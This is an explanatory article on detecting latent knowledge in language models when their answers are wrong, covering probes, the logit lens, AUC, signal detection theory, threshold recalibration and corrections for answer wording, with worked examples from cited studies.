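# Detecting what a language model knows when its final answer is wrong

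## What a wrong answer leaves unread

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question in small pieces, and before each piece it computes a score for every piece that could come next. The user sees the answer but not the scores. Sometimes a model shows latent discrimination, which means that its answer is wrong but the scores, or other numbers inside the model, still separate correct answers from incorrect ones better than chance.

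Many researchers take latent discrimination as a sign that models know more than their answers show. If they are right, anyone checking a model's work could examine the numbers behind an answer to catch errors that aren't apparent from the answer itself. But the numbers can also favour the correct answer for reasons that have little to do with knowledge, and explaining those reasons requires some detail about how a model produces an answer.

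### How a model arrives at an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, usually of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Each token in the text becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Small models have about a dozen layers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126. Each layer adds something to the vector and passes on the sum. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector after "river" than after "money". Another part, the multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) connects it with the retrieval of facts. A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position.

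To choose the next token, the model compares the last layer's hidden state at the end of the text with a learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit, which can be negative. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a toy customer-service model whose hidden state has two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5. The token for looking up an order has the learned vector (2.0, 1.0), so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The tokens for escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request have logits of 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

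A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

For the four tokens above, this gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so the model would answer the request with a denial about twice in a hundred runs. A setting called temperature divides the logits before softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the top token's probability to 0.869, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453, but the order of the tokens stays the same. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one.

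Choosing token by token can itself produce a wrong answer. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.5 but leads to many different answers, none with more than a 0.3 chance from there, while token B has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single answer nine times in ten. Greedy choice, which takes the most probable token at each step, picks A and ends with an answer whose overall probability is at most 0.15, even though the answer through B has a probability of 0.36. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) reports how often greedy choice and sampling were right on about 1,700 factual questions with short answers. Averaged over three models, greedy choice got 21.2 percent right, and taking the most probable of 1,000 sampled answers got 22.3 percent. Choosing token by token therefore explains some of the errors, but few.

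### Where to read

A hypothetical model must answer YES or NO to whether a claim is true. It gives YES a probability of 0.70 for the false claim "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and 0.95 for the true claim "Canberra is the capital of Australia". Greedy decoding picks the more probable answer, which is YES for both claims, so only the probabilities distinguish the true claim from the false one.

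The same thing is visible in the margin, which is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO. The margin is 0.85 for Sydney and 2.94 for Canberra. The answer changes to NO only when the margin drops below zero. The threshold offset is how far the average margin is from zero, in standard deviations.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions was valid. Half were valid, and the other half had been made invalid by a single change of meaning. The model answered YES every time, but its margin for YES over NO tended to be higher for the valid conclusions.

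An investigator can therefore look at the model's answer, its output probabilities or its hidden states. Anyone can see the answer, but for a yes-or-no question it has only two possible values. The output probabilities contain more information, but the developer may not make them available. In that case, an investigator can estimate them by repeated sampling. At temperature 1, a thousand runs would return NO about 300 times for Sydney and about 50 times for Canberra. Reading hidden states requires access to the model's internals, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from small models that anyone can download.

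When the choice is limited to YES and NO, the answer depends only on the margin, and the margin depends only on the last hidden state. Each step can lose information about correctness but cannot add any, so a good enough reading of the last hidden state will predict correctness at least as well as the margin, and the margin at least as well as the answer.

Nobody can read a hidden state by eye, so researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden state as input and predicts some property, such as whether a claim is true. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight learned from labeled examples and adds up the results. If a hidden state has 4,000 numbers, a linear probe can normally fit 500 training examples perfectly even when the labels are random. Testing on new examples guards against mistaking this memorization for a real pattern. Barez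 and colleagues also recommend a control task, in which the same probe is trained on random labels and its accuracy shows how much of its success comes from its own flexibility.

The logit lens, which needs no labels, applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer and shows which token ranks highest at that layer. In our example it might show NO ahead of YES at layer 15 for the Sydney claim, with YES overtaking it later. That would be suggestive, but the lens relies on middle layers using the same format as the last one, and often they do not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. The paper's tuned lens adds a translation for each layer, trained so that the result matches the model's final output. This gives cleaner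 readings, but when the model gets a question wrong, the training pulls the lens towards the wrong answer. Even when a reading is clean, later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out.

### Measuring discrimination by counting pairs

The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. You can compute it just by counting. Here are six invented claims, including the two about Australia.

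| Claim | True? | Probability of YES | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | yes | 0.95 | YES |
| Ottawa is the capital of Canada | yes | 0.90 | YES |
| Ankara is the capital of Turkey | yes | 0.72 | YES |
| Istanbul is the capital of Turkey | no | 0.80 | YES |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | no | 0.70 | YES |
| Toronto is the capital of Canada | no | 0.60 | YES |

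The AUC is the share of pairs of one true and one false claim in which the true claim has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Here there are nine pairs. Canberra and Ottawa each score above all three false claims, while Ankara scores above Sydney and Toronto but below Istanbul. The true claim therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, an AUC of 0.89. A score with no information gets 0.5 on average and a perfect one gets 1. The emitted answers tie in every pair, so their AUC is exactly 0.5. For the 1,200 logical conclusions, Villuri and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.887 for the margin and 0.964 for the best probe, against 0.5 for the answers.

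AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so raising every score by the same amount doesn't change it, even if every answer becomes YES. AUC also pools different questions. Most of the nine pairs above compare a claim about one country with a claim about another. When both claims are about the same country, the true one scores higher in two cases out of three. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge of a fact by this narrower kind of ranking, which compares only candidate answers to the same question.

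An AUC covers all cutoffs, so it can't be compared directly with a detection rate at one cutoff. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) makes this comparison for Qwen 2.5 7B on clinical cases written by physicians. A linear probe separated hazardous cases from benign ones with an AUC of 0.982, while the model's written output caught 45.1 percent of the hazards. The paper subtracts one from the other to get a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. But if the probe's scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.982 puts the groups about three standard deviations apart, and a strict enough cutoff on those scores would also catch only 45 percent of the hazards. Some of the 53 points could therefore come from a strict cutoff in the output, with little information lost.

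### From a gap to knowledge

To get from latent discrimination to the claim that a model knows better than it answers, one needs four premises:

1. On questions the model answers wrongly, some score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.
2. The score does so because it carries information about correctness, and not about something that accompanies correctness.
3. The information was in the model and did not come from the measuring instrument.
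4. The model can use it.

The conclusion is that the model knows what its answer conceals.

A high AUC over all questions does not establish Premise 1. When a model answers most questions correctly, a probe can score well overall and still do poorly on the few questions the model gets wrong. With the larger Qwen3-4B, Villuri and colleagues found a probe AUC of 0.989 over all trials. On the 82 trials that the model answered wrongly, the AUC was 0.771 and the probe gave the correct verdict 63.4 percent of the time, which is still better than chance.

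The table of capitals shows how premise 2 can fail. In each country, the false claim names the better-known city, so a score that was lower for famous cities would rank all three true claims above the false ones without containing any information about capitals. Adding claims about countries where the famous city is the capital, such as Paris or London, would test whether the true claims still rank higher.

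Premise 3 is mostly a concern for probes, because a probe learns from labels that the researcher supplies. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that the hidden state encodes from one that a sufficiently complex probe can compute from it. For example, if a hidden state preserves the letters of a city's name, a large enough probe trained on enough labelled capitals could learn a list of capitals, and that list would be in the probe rather than the model. The objection mostly doesn't apply to output probabilities, since no one trains anything to read them, though the wording of the question may still contain a hint.

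A hidden state can hold information from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe can still detect it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports a probe that detected corrupted material in a model's context almost perfectly but did not predict whether the final answer would be wrong. Prompting the model again in response to the probe's signal corrected wrong runs and broke correct ones at similar rates, so the probe had not detected a correct answer ready for use. To test premise 4 properly, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

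Both verbs in the conclusion can mislead. Anyone with access to the output probabilities can see the 0.70 for Sydney, although "conceals" suggests that it is hidden. "Knows" can claim too much because, as Gekhman and colleagues note, knowing that an answer is wrong does not guarantee knowing the right one. A model might give Sydney a low score and still be unable to tell whether the capital is Canberra, Melbourne or Perth.

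### How much a gap should change one's mind

Few experiments settle all four premises at once, so it helps to measure how strongly a given result supports the conclusion. The measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model knows the answer divided by its probability if the model does not. Multiplying the prior odds that the model knows the answer by this ratio gives the updated odds.

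Suppose a model is equally likely to know or not know an answer. Suppose also that a gap between scores and answers appears in 90 percent of cases where the model knows the answer and in 75 percent of cases where it does not, because famous names and other factors also produce gaps. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2, so finding a gap changes the odds of knowledge from 1 to 1 to 1.2 to 1, and the probability from 50 percent to about 55 percent. The gap is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, even though it is what we would expect to find if the model knew the answer.

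Suppose a better experiment removes those other sources, so that a gap appears in only 5 percent of cases where the model lacks the knowledge. The ratio is then 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and the probability rises from 50 percent to about 95 percent. The gap can be the same size in both experiments, but it is stronger evidence in the second because it would appear less often without knowledge.

When five probes are trained on the same set of claims, the fifth success adds much less evidence than the first, because all five can use any cue in those claims. If the results were independent, five with a ratio of 1.2 each would multiply to about 2.5, enough to reach 71 percent.

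## Ranking and the decision threshold

The simplest explanation other than hidden knowledge is a badly placed decision threshold, which can make a model give the same answer to every claim even when its margin ranks the claims well. Psychologists had the same problem when they tested people's perception and memory, and their solution, signal detection theory, applies to models almost unchanged.

### Two quantities in one accuracy

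*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes a memory test with 25 studied faces and 25 new ones. Participant A answers "old" to 84 percent of the studied faces and 16 percent of the new ones, for an accuracy of 84 percent. Participant B answers "old" to 98 percent of the studied faces and 50 percent of the new ones, for an accuracy of 74 percent. B answers "old" more readily than A, and accuracy depends on that readiness as well as on memory, so B's lower accuracy does not by itself show that B has the worse memory.

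The theory assumes that each face produces a memory signal of some strength, and that a person answers "old" when the strength exceeds a threshold. In the simplest version, the strengths for old and new faces follow two bell curves of equal width. The sensitivity, d′ (read "d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the centres. Both follow from the hit rate H, which is the share of old faces that get the answer "old", and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of new faces that get it:

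d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.98) is about 2.05. Participant A has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0, while Participant B has a d′ of 2.05 and a c of about −1. Their memories are about equally good, but B's accuracy is ten points lower because B answers "old" too easily.

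When a model answers a yes-or-no question, the margin takes the place of the memory signal and the threshold is zero. The threshold offset measures much the same displacement as c, but in standard deviations of all the margins together. Its sign is also reversed, so a positive offset means a lean towards YES. Two models can have nearly the same accuracy but lean in opposite directions. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on a test of when to call a software tool. Their accuracies, averaged over cases that needed the tool and cases that did not, were 0.65 and 0.64. One model rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

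If a model answers YES to everything, H and F are both 1, z(1) is infinite, and the answers reveal nothing about d′. The margins still do. Take one true and one false claim at random. The difference between their margins is d′ on average, and its standard deviation is √2, because the two variances of 1 add up to 2. The true claim has the higher margin whenever this difference is above zero, so

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

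where Φ is the inverse of z and gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. A similar argument gives the best accuracy a threshold can reach when half the claims are true. The best threshold lies midway between the two centres, d′/2 from each, so the accuracy is Φ(d′/2).

Both formulas require the two curves to have equal widths. If the standard deviation of the margins is σ times as large for true claims as for false ones, and d′ is measured in units of the false claims' standard deviation, the √2 becomes √(1 + σ²), as Selker, van den Bergh and colleagues (2019) explain in *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings*. Unequal widths may be usual for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, fitted such curves to the probabilities that three models assigned to their own answers to factual questions, and found unequal widths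 in all 42 conditions. A d′ calculated from an AUC is therefore a convenient unit, but it only sometimes describes the scores accurately.

### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues use 1,200 logical conclusions drawn from 30 patterns of proof, each 8 to 16 steps long and written out in 20 subject areas. The model sees the premises as a numbered list, followed by a candidate conclusion, and must answer in one word whether the conclusion follows. Each of the 600 arguments appears once with its true conclusion and once with an altered one. In 527 cases the alteration reverses the conclusion's polarity, for example by adding or removing a "not". In 46 it replaces one thing with another from the premises, and in 27 it swaps parts of the sentence, so that the altered conclusion uses nearly the same words as the true one.

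Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all of these and to 503 further invalid conclusions generated by fixed rules. Its average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart along the margin. From this separation, the formula predicts an AUC of Φ(1.72/√2) = Φ(1.216) = 0.888, which agrees with the measured 0.887. It also predicts a best accuracy of Φ(0.86), or about 80.5 percent.

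To see whether a better threshold would reach that figure, the researchers chose a threshold using 29 of the 30 proof patterns, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every pattern. Accuracy rose from 50.0 to 81.0 percent, and the chosen threshold was close to 2.93 each time. At a margin of 2.93, YES is about 19 times as probable as NO and has 95 percent of their combined probability. The margin's standard deviation was roughly 0.63, so the model gave YES between 84 and 98.5 percent for most conclusions, valid or not. The differences within that range carry the information about validity, and the usual 50 percent cutoff discards them because it labels the whole range YES.

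This repair is good evidence that the model's output already contained the information. Using the same number for every question adds no information about which of the 1,200 conclusions are valid, so the repair must rely on the order the margins already had.

A probe trained on the hidden states at layer 18 did somewhat better. On proof patterns it had not seen, it reached an AUC of 0.964 and gave the correct verdict 89.8 percent of the time. Valid and invalid conclusions were 2.28 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction. Their separation in the margin was about 75 percent as large.

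It is less certain how much of the ranking reflects logic. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe could still separate valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included. Many altered conclusions are implausible by themselves, especially negated ones, for which the conclusion alone gave an AUC of 0.933. When the alteration only switched who did what to whom, the conclusion alone gave 0.592 and the full question gave 0.915. Some of the signal therefore depends on the premises, but the overall figures also reflect plausibility. The researchers tested this with probes but not with the margin, so it is unclear how much of the margin's 0.887 comes from plausibility.

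### Other ways to move the threshold

Researchers corrected language models' decision thresholds well before they connected those thresholds with hidden knowledge. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 favoured answers that appeared near the end of the prompt or were common in its training data. They measured this bias by giving the model an empty question, such as "N/A", and then adjusted its probabilities so that it favoured no answer to that question. This raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes a later method that replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts.

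Villuri and colleagues raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy to only 55.9 percent when they estimated its bias from an empty question. The estimate varied by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder, so the model's lean towards YES differed between real and empty arguments. Setting the threshold at the median margin of the real questions gave 81.0 percent, the same as fitting it with labels. This needs no labels, but it requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid. If only a tenth were valid, a threshold at the median would accept at least four invalid conclusions for every valid one.

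Worked examples had much the same effect as a new threshold. The researchers put four solved problems in the prompt and compared the margins with and without them on 1,120 trials. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and accuracy rose to 81.9 percent, but the AUC only rose from 0.880 to 0.893. This suggests that the examples mostly taught the model how often to say NO, rather than how to check proofs. However, the rank correlation between the two sets of margins was 0.79, which shows that the examples did more than shift every margin equally. A uniform shift would have left the correlation at 1.

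Letting the model write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2 percent. No threshold on the original margin could produce accuracy that high, so the reasoning must have improved the ranking as well.

### Ninety ways of asking

If the threshold is the main problem, rewording the question should change the offset but leave the ranking mostly unchanged. Villuri and colleagues tested this on five models from three families, using three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options, for a total of 120 configurations. In the 90 configurations where the labels were meaningful words, the rank correlation between accuracy and the size of the offset was −0.93, and accuracy was at chance when the offset exceeded about two standard deviations.

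Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because accuracy falls as the offset grows for any margin with a fixed ranking. For two equal bell curves with a d′ of 1.72, the accuracy is 81 percent at an offset of zero, 65 percent at one standard deviation and 52 percent at two. The experiment showed that the ranking was nearly fixed. Within a model, the AUC varied two to eight times less than the accuracy. Fitting one threshold per configuration cut the standard deviation of the 4B model's accuracy from 0.107 to 0.022.

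The threshold has to be refitted for each wording. A threshold fitted to one wording gave 77 to 83 percent on others with similar offsets, but only 63 to 75 percent where the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

Other work finds that the threshold moves more easily than the ranking. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and told them that either 20 or 80 percent came from an AI. The threshold shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where the model did not give almost every text the same answer, while sensitivity (d′) shifted reliably in only three of them. Dong and colleagues moved the threshold by adding a vector to the hidden states, without significantly changing sensitivity.

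Models can also lean towards NO. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool made sense in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could determine well, 18 answered YES less often than they should have. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model leaned in opposite directions. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), the best cutoff for the probability of "yes" was below the usual 0.5 in six of nine combinations of model and dataset, so the usual cutoff produced too many "no" answers in those six. A lean can also arise before a model is trained to be agreeable. Qwen3-0.6B already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations towards YES before that stage.

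### When the ranking is backwards

In the other 30 configurations, the model had to answer with an arbitrary letter, such as "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, meaning that the invalid conclusion scored higher for "follows" than the valid one in 97 percent of pairs.

No threshold can repair a reversed ranking. A cutoff in the middle makes nearly every answer wrong, and the best threshold is one so far out that every answer is the same, which gives 50 percent accuracy. Reversing the answers would work, since a margin with an AUC of 0.03 contains as much information as one with 0.97, but someone has to know that they need reversing. Villuri and colleagues interpret the result as a failure to connect the verdict with the letter that stands for it.

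Reversal also happens with ordinary words. Laubrock tested models on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and read their scores for "True" and "False". In two models not yet trained as assistants, a probe separated true from false statements perfectly. The scores of OLMo 2 7B had a d′ of 0.80 (an AUC of about 0.71), while those of Apertus 1.5 8B had a d′ of −0.88 (an AUC of about 0.27). Both models answered "False" almost every time, as they would with a simple offset, but moving the threshold to the middle would have lowered Apertus's accuracy from 50 percent to about 33.

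A likely reason is that the scores depended on whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". A probe that Laubrock trained on plain statements made this error when he applied it to negated ones, although he did not test whether the model's answers matched the probe's output item by item. Training on example dialogues raised the d′ of the Apertus answers to the highest value the test could register. The information was therefore already in the hidden states before this training, but the model used it wrongly when answering, and no change of threshold could fix that.

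### Larger models

The smallest model has by far the largest threshold problem. In Qwen3 4B and 8B, about half the margins were already positive, as they should be when half the conclusions are valid.

| Verification of 1,200 conclusions | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choice limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
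| AUC, margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model does worse than the 4B model in free text because it sometimes fails to follow the format. Of its 1,200 responses, 113 contained neither YES nor NO, and 93.7 percent of the rest were correct. Limiting the choice to YES or NO raises its accuracy from 84.8 to 94.3 percent without a fitted threshold, so the threshold contributed nothing to the rise to 94.2 percent that Villuri and colleagues count as a success for their correction.

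The probe's advantage over the margin shrinks from 0.076 at 0.6B to 0.010 at 4B and 0.008 at 8B, and the confidence intervals at the larger sizes barely exclude zero. At 4B, valid and invalid conclusions were 3.74 standard deviations apart along both the margin and the probe's direction. If both groups were normally distributed with equal variance, that separation would give an AUC of 0.996 for both measures. Both measured AUCs are lower, so the formula that fitted the smallest model well no longer holds.

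### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers contain no information, comparing the margin with a probe helps show why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases and make a different prediction about repair for each.

| Case | Margin | Probe | What should repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | ranks well | ranks well | a new threshold, or worked examples that move it |
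| Concealed | near chance | ranks well | only a method that uses the hidden states |
| Absent | near chance | near chance | nothing that relies on the existing states |

A probe should beat the model's answers in both the miscalibrated and the concealed case, so only a probe that beats the margin is evidence of concealment. Real models can also be a mix of the two. Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated on the logic task, but the probe's lead of 0.076 over the margin is evidence of a small amount of concealment. A reversed margin doesn't fit any of the three cases, because it is far from chance but a new threshold cannot help. "Absent" means only that a linear probe found nothing. The model might still solve the problem if it could write out its reasoning, because that would produce new hidden states.

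A second task tested whether the method would report a gap where there was none. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the model must judge a claim about where it ends. Every false endpoint is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the claim alone doesn't indicate whether it is true. A probe given only the claim had an AUC of exactly 0.500.

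Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to everything. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both close to the chance level of 0.5, so there was little signal to detect. On paths of two or three moves, the AUC was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe. The larger Qwen3-1.7B was a clearer case of miscalibration. Its answers were right only 52.5 percent of the time, but its margin had an AUC of 0.799, and a new threshold raised accuracy to 70.9 percent.

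The results on short maze paths count against the view that the output conceals little. The margin's AUC of 0.587 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.31 and the probe's AUC of 0.704 to about 0.76, so the margin kept only about 40 percent of the separation that the probe found. On the logic task it kept 75 percent. The maze task rules out plausibility as a cue, and it is also where the smallest model's output left out most of what a probe could detect.

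### The 4B model's 82 errors

Even a well-calibrated model makes mistakes, and a probe can seem to show that the model knew the right answer in those cases too. Of the 82 conclusions that Qwen3-4B got wrong in free text, the probe of Villuri and colleagues judged 52 correctly. Over all 1,200 conclusions, the probe judged 1,140 correctly, or 95.0 percent. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

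| | Probe right | Probe wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 1,088 | 30 | 1,118 |
| Model wrong | 52 | 30 | 82 |
| Total | 1,140 | 60 | 1,200 |

The probe corrects 52 errors but makes about 30 new ones on conclusions that the model had judged correctly. Replacing all the model's answers with the probe's would therefore add about 22 correct answers, or 1.8 percentage points. Gaining all 52 would require knowing in advance which of the model's answers were wrong.

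Two imperfect readers of the same material will correct some of each other's mistakes unless all the mistakes of one are also mistakes of the other. On a yes-or-no question, a coin flip would correct about 41 of the model's 82 errors but make about 559 correct answers wrong. A second reader that is right 80 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the model's, would correct about 66 of the errors, more than the probe does, but make about 224 correct answers wrong. The net gain, which is the number of answers corrected minus the number made wrong, depends only on the difference between the two readers' accuracies. The number corrected depends on how much their mistakes overlap, so a high number can simply mean that the second reader makes different mistakes.

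The same thing happens with two slightly different copies of one model, such as copies given different wordings of the same question. Each would correct some of the other's errors, but this would not show that either copy had been hiding the answers.

It is uncertain how far the probe's accuracy on these errors exceeds chance. If the 82 trials were independent, the 95 percent interval would be about 53 to 74 percent, but in practice it would be somewhat wider because conclusions from the same proof pattern resemble each other. The margin's AUC on these trials must be close to 0, because wrong answers usually occur when a valid conclusion has a negative margin or an invalid one has a positive margin. So the probe detected a signal that was either absent from the margin or outweighed in it. That signal could be the logic of the argument, but it could also be the plausibility of the conclusion,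 which a probe can detect without the premises.

### How much is already in the output

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already present in the output scores. This is well supported for their logic task. A single new decision threshold raised the 0.6B model from 50.0 to 81.0 percent. The probe reached 89.8 percent, so the new threshold closed 78 percent of the gap. The 4B and 8B models had hardly any gap to close.

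In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models logic problems with three possible answers: true, false and unknown. The 9B model answered "unknown" to 999 of 1,000 problems, and so got a third of them right. The researchers added one constant to every score for "true" and another to every score for "false". They chose the constants so that the model gave the three answers about equally often on a separate set of unlabelled problems. In one problem whose correct answer was "true", the scores were −5.89 for "true" and −3.49 for "unknown". Adding 3.25 raised the score for "true" to −2.64, which made the model's answer correct.

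| Qwen3.5 model | Original accuracy | With two constants | Probe | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 33.3% | 38.1% | 66.1% | 15% |
| 4B | 33.3% | 57.0% | 77.4% | 54% |
| 9B | 33.3% | 60.2% | 83.0% | 54% |

The test set used different vocabulary from the problems used for fitting. The constants helped every model, and for the 9B model they corrected 371 wrong answers and made 102 correct ones wrong. But they closed only about half the gap at 4B and 9B, and very little at 2B. Like the results for short maze paths and negated statements, this shows that a misplaced threshold can be a large part of the explanation but not most of it.

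The conclusion also rests on a narrow range of models and tasks. Villuri and colleagues used synthetic problems in English and no model larger than 8B, and they acknowledge both limits. The probe's lead shrank as the models grew, which suggests that larger models would have even less hidden knowledge on tasks like these, but three sizes of one model family are too few to establish that. The tasks also give the model a finished answer to judge. Gekhman and colleagues instead ranked several candidate answers to the same factual question and found a 40 percent relative advantage for hidden states. A misplaced yes-or-no threshold cannot explain that advantage, because adding the same number to every candidate's score leaves their order unchanged.

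## What the probability of an answer measures

Ranking several candidate answers to the same question by probability avoids the problem of a misplaced yes-or-no threshold, but each answer's probability depends on its wording as well as its content. A right answer can rank low because it is long or oddly phrased, or high because it is a common phrase that would fit almost any question.

### From tokens to a whole answer

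The probability of a whole answer, its string probability, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the question and the tokens before it:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The vertical bar means "given". No factor is above 1, so an extra token can never raise the product. An answer of four tokens with a probability of 0.6 each has a total probability of 0.13, lower than a one-token answer with a probability of 0.2. Researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and call its negative the surprisal.

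In an example from *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021), GPT-3 completed the sentence "The bar closed because". The answer "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. The first was therefore about 55 times as probable, although both times explain the closing equally well. A worse explanation, "it was crowded", was more probable than either.

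Rare wording has a similar effect. When asked which nation in North America has the most people, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability, even though what the model had learned about populations was the same.

### Competition between wordings

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so each wording of an answer leaves less for the others. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. One of their examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. With invented probabilities, the problem looks like this:

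| Answer | Probability | Among the options? |
|---|---|---|
| bathtub | 0.45 | no |
| a bath | 0.25 | no |
| tub | 0.10 | no |
| puddle | 0.05 | yes |
| whirlpool bath | 0.02 | yes |
| cup or coffee cup | 0.01 | yes |
| any other text | 0.12 | no |

The four ways of naming a bath have a total probability of 0.82, so the model would name a bath about four times in five if it wrote its own answer. An examiner who picks the most probable option still gets "puddle" and marks the model wrong.

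Competition cannot change which option is chosen when the probability outside the options is smaller than the top option's lead. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, consider a case where the top option has a probability of 0.55, the next has 0.35, and other text has the remaining 0.10. Even if all of that 0.10 went to rewordings of the second option, its total would be only 0.45, still below 0.55. In the bath example, 0.92 lies outside the options and the lead is 0.03, so competition can change the choice.

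Listing the options in the prompt removes most of the competition. For models trained to follow instructions and given two worked examples in the prompt, Wiegreffe and colleagues calculated that competition could have affected at most 5 percent of answers on each of three multiple-choice datasets. But accuracy did not always improve. GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, which were not trained to follow instructions, were most accurate with the prompt that put the least probability on the options.

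The researchers also measured the effects of the answer options and the question separately. On exam questions, showing only the options raised their combined probability from 0 to 67 percent on average. Adding the question raised it by only 3 more points, but raised accuracy by 12. An answer can therefore have a high probability mostly because it appears in the prompt.

### Two corrections and what they assume

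Length normalisation replaces the sum of an answer's token log-probabilities with their average. It assumes that how improbable the answer's wording is to begin with can be estimated from its length. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this often works because a phrase with more tokens is also rarer if the tokens in a vocabulary are about equally common.

The assumption fails for long names with a predictable ending. Suppose a model gives the first token of "Ouagadougou" a probability of 0.01 and each of the next three 0.99, because hardly anything else starts that way. The whole name has a probability just under 0.01, but the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 0.31, which is higher than the 0.25 of a competing one-token answer.

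The other correction divides the answer's probability by its probability without the question:

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral text)

Holtzman and colleagues used "? the answer is:" as the neutral text for CommonsenseQA, a dataset of everyday questions. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0001 after that text and "puddle" has 0.001, then the right option in the bath example, "whirlpool bath", scores higher, with 200 against 50 for "puddle".

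Dividing gave the best or joint-best accuracy on 62 to 87 percent of the datasets, depending on the model. Four datasets show how much the benefit varies for the largest GPT-3 model. The "neutral text only" column gives the accuracy of picking the most probable option without the question.

| Dataset | Neutral text only | Plain probability | Average per token | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
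| OpenBookQA | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| ARC Easy | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

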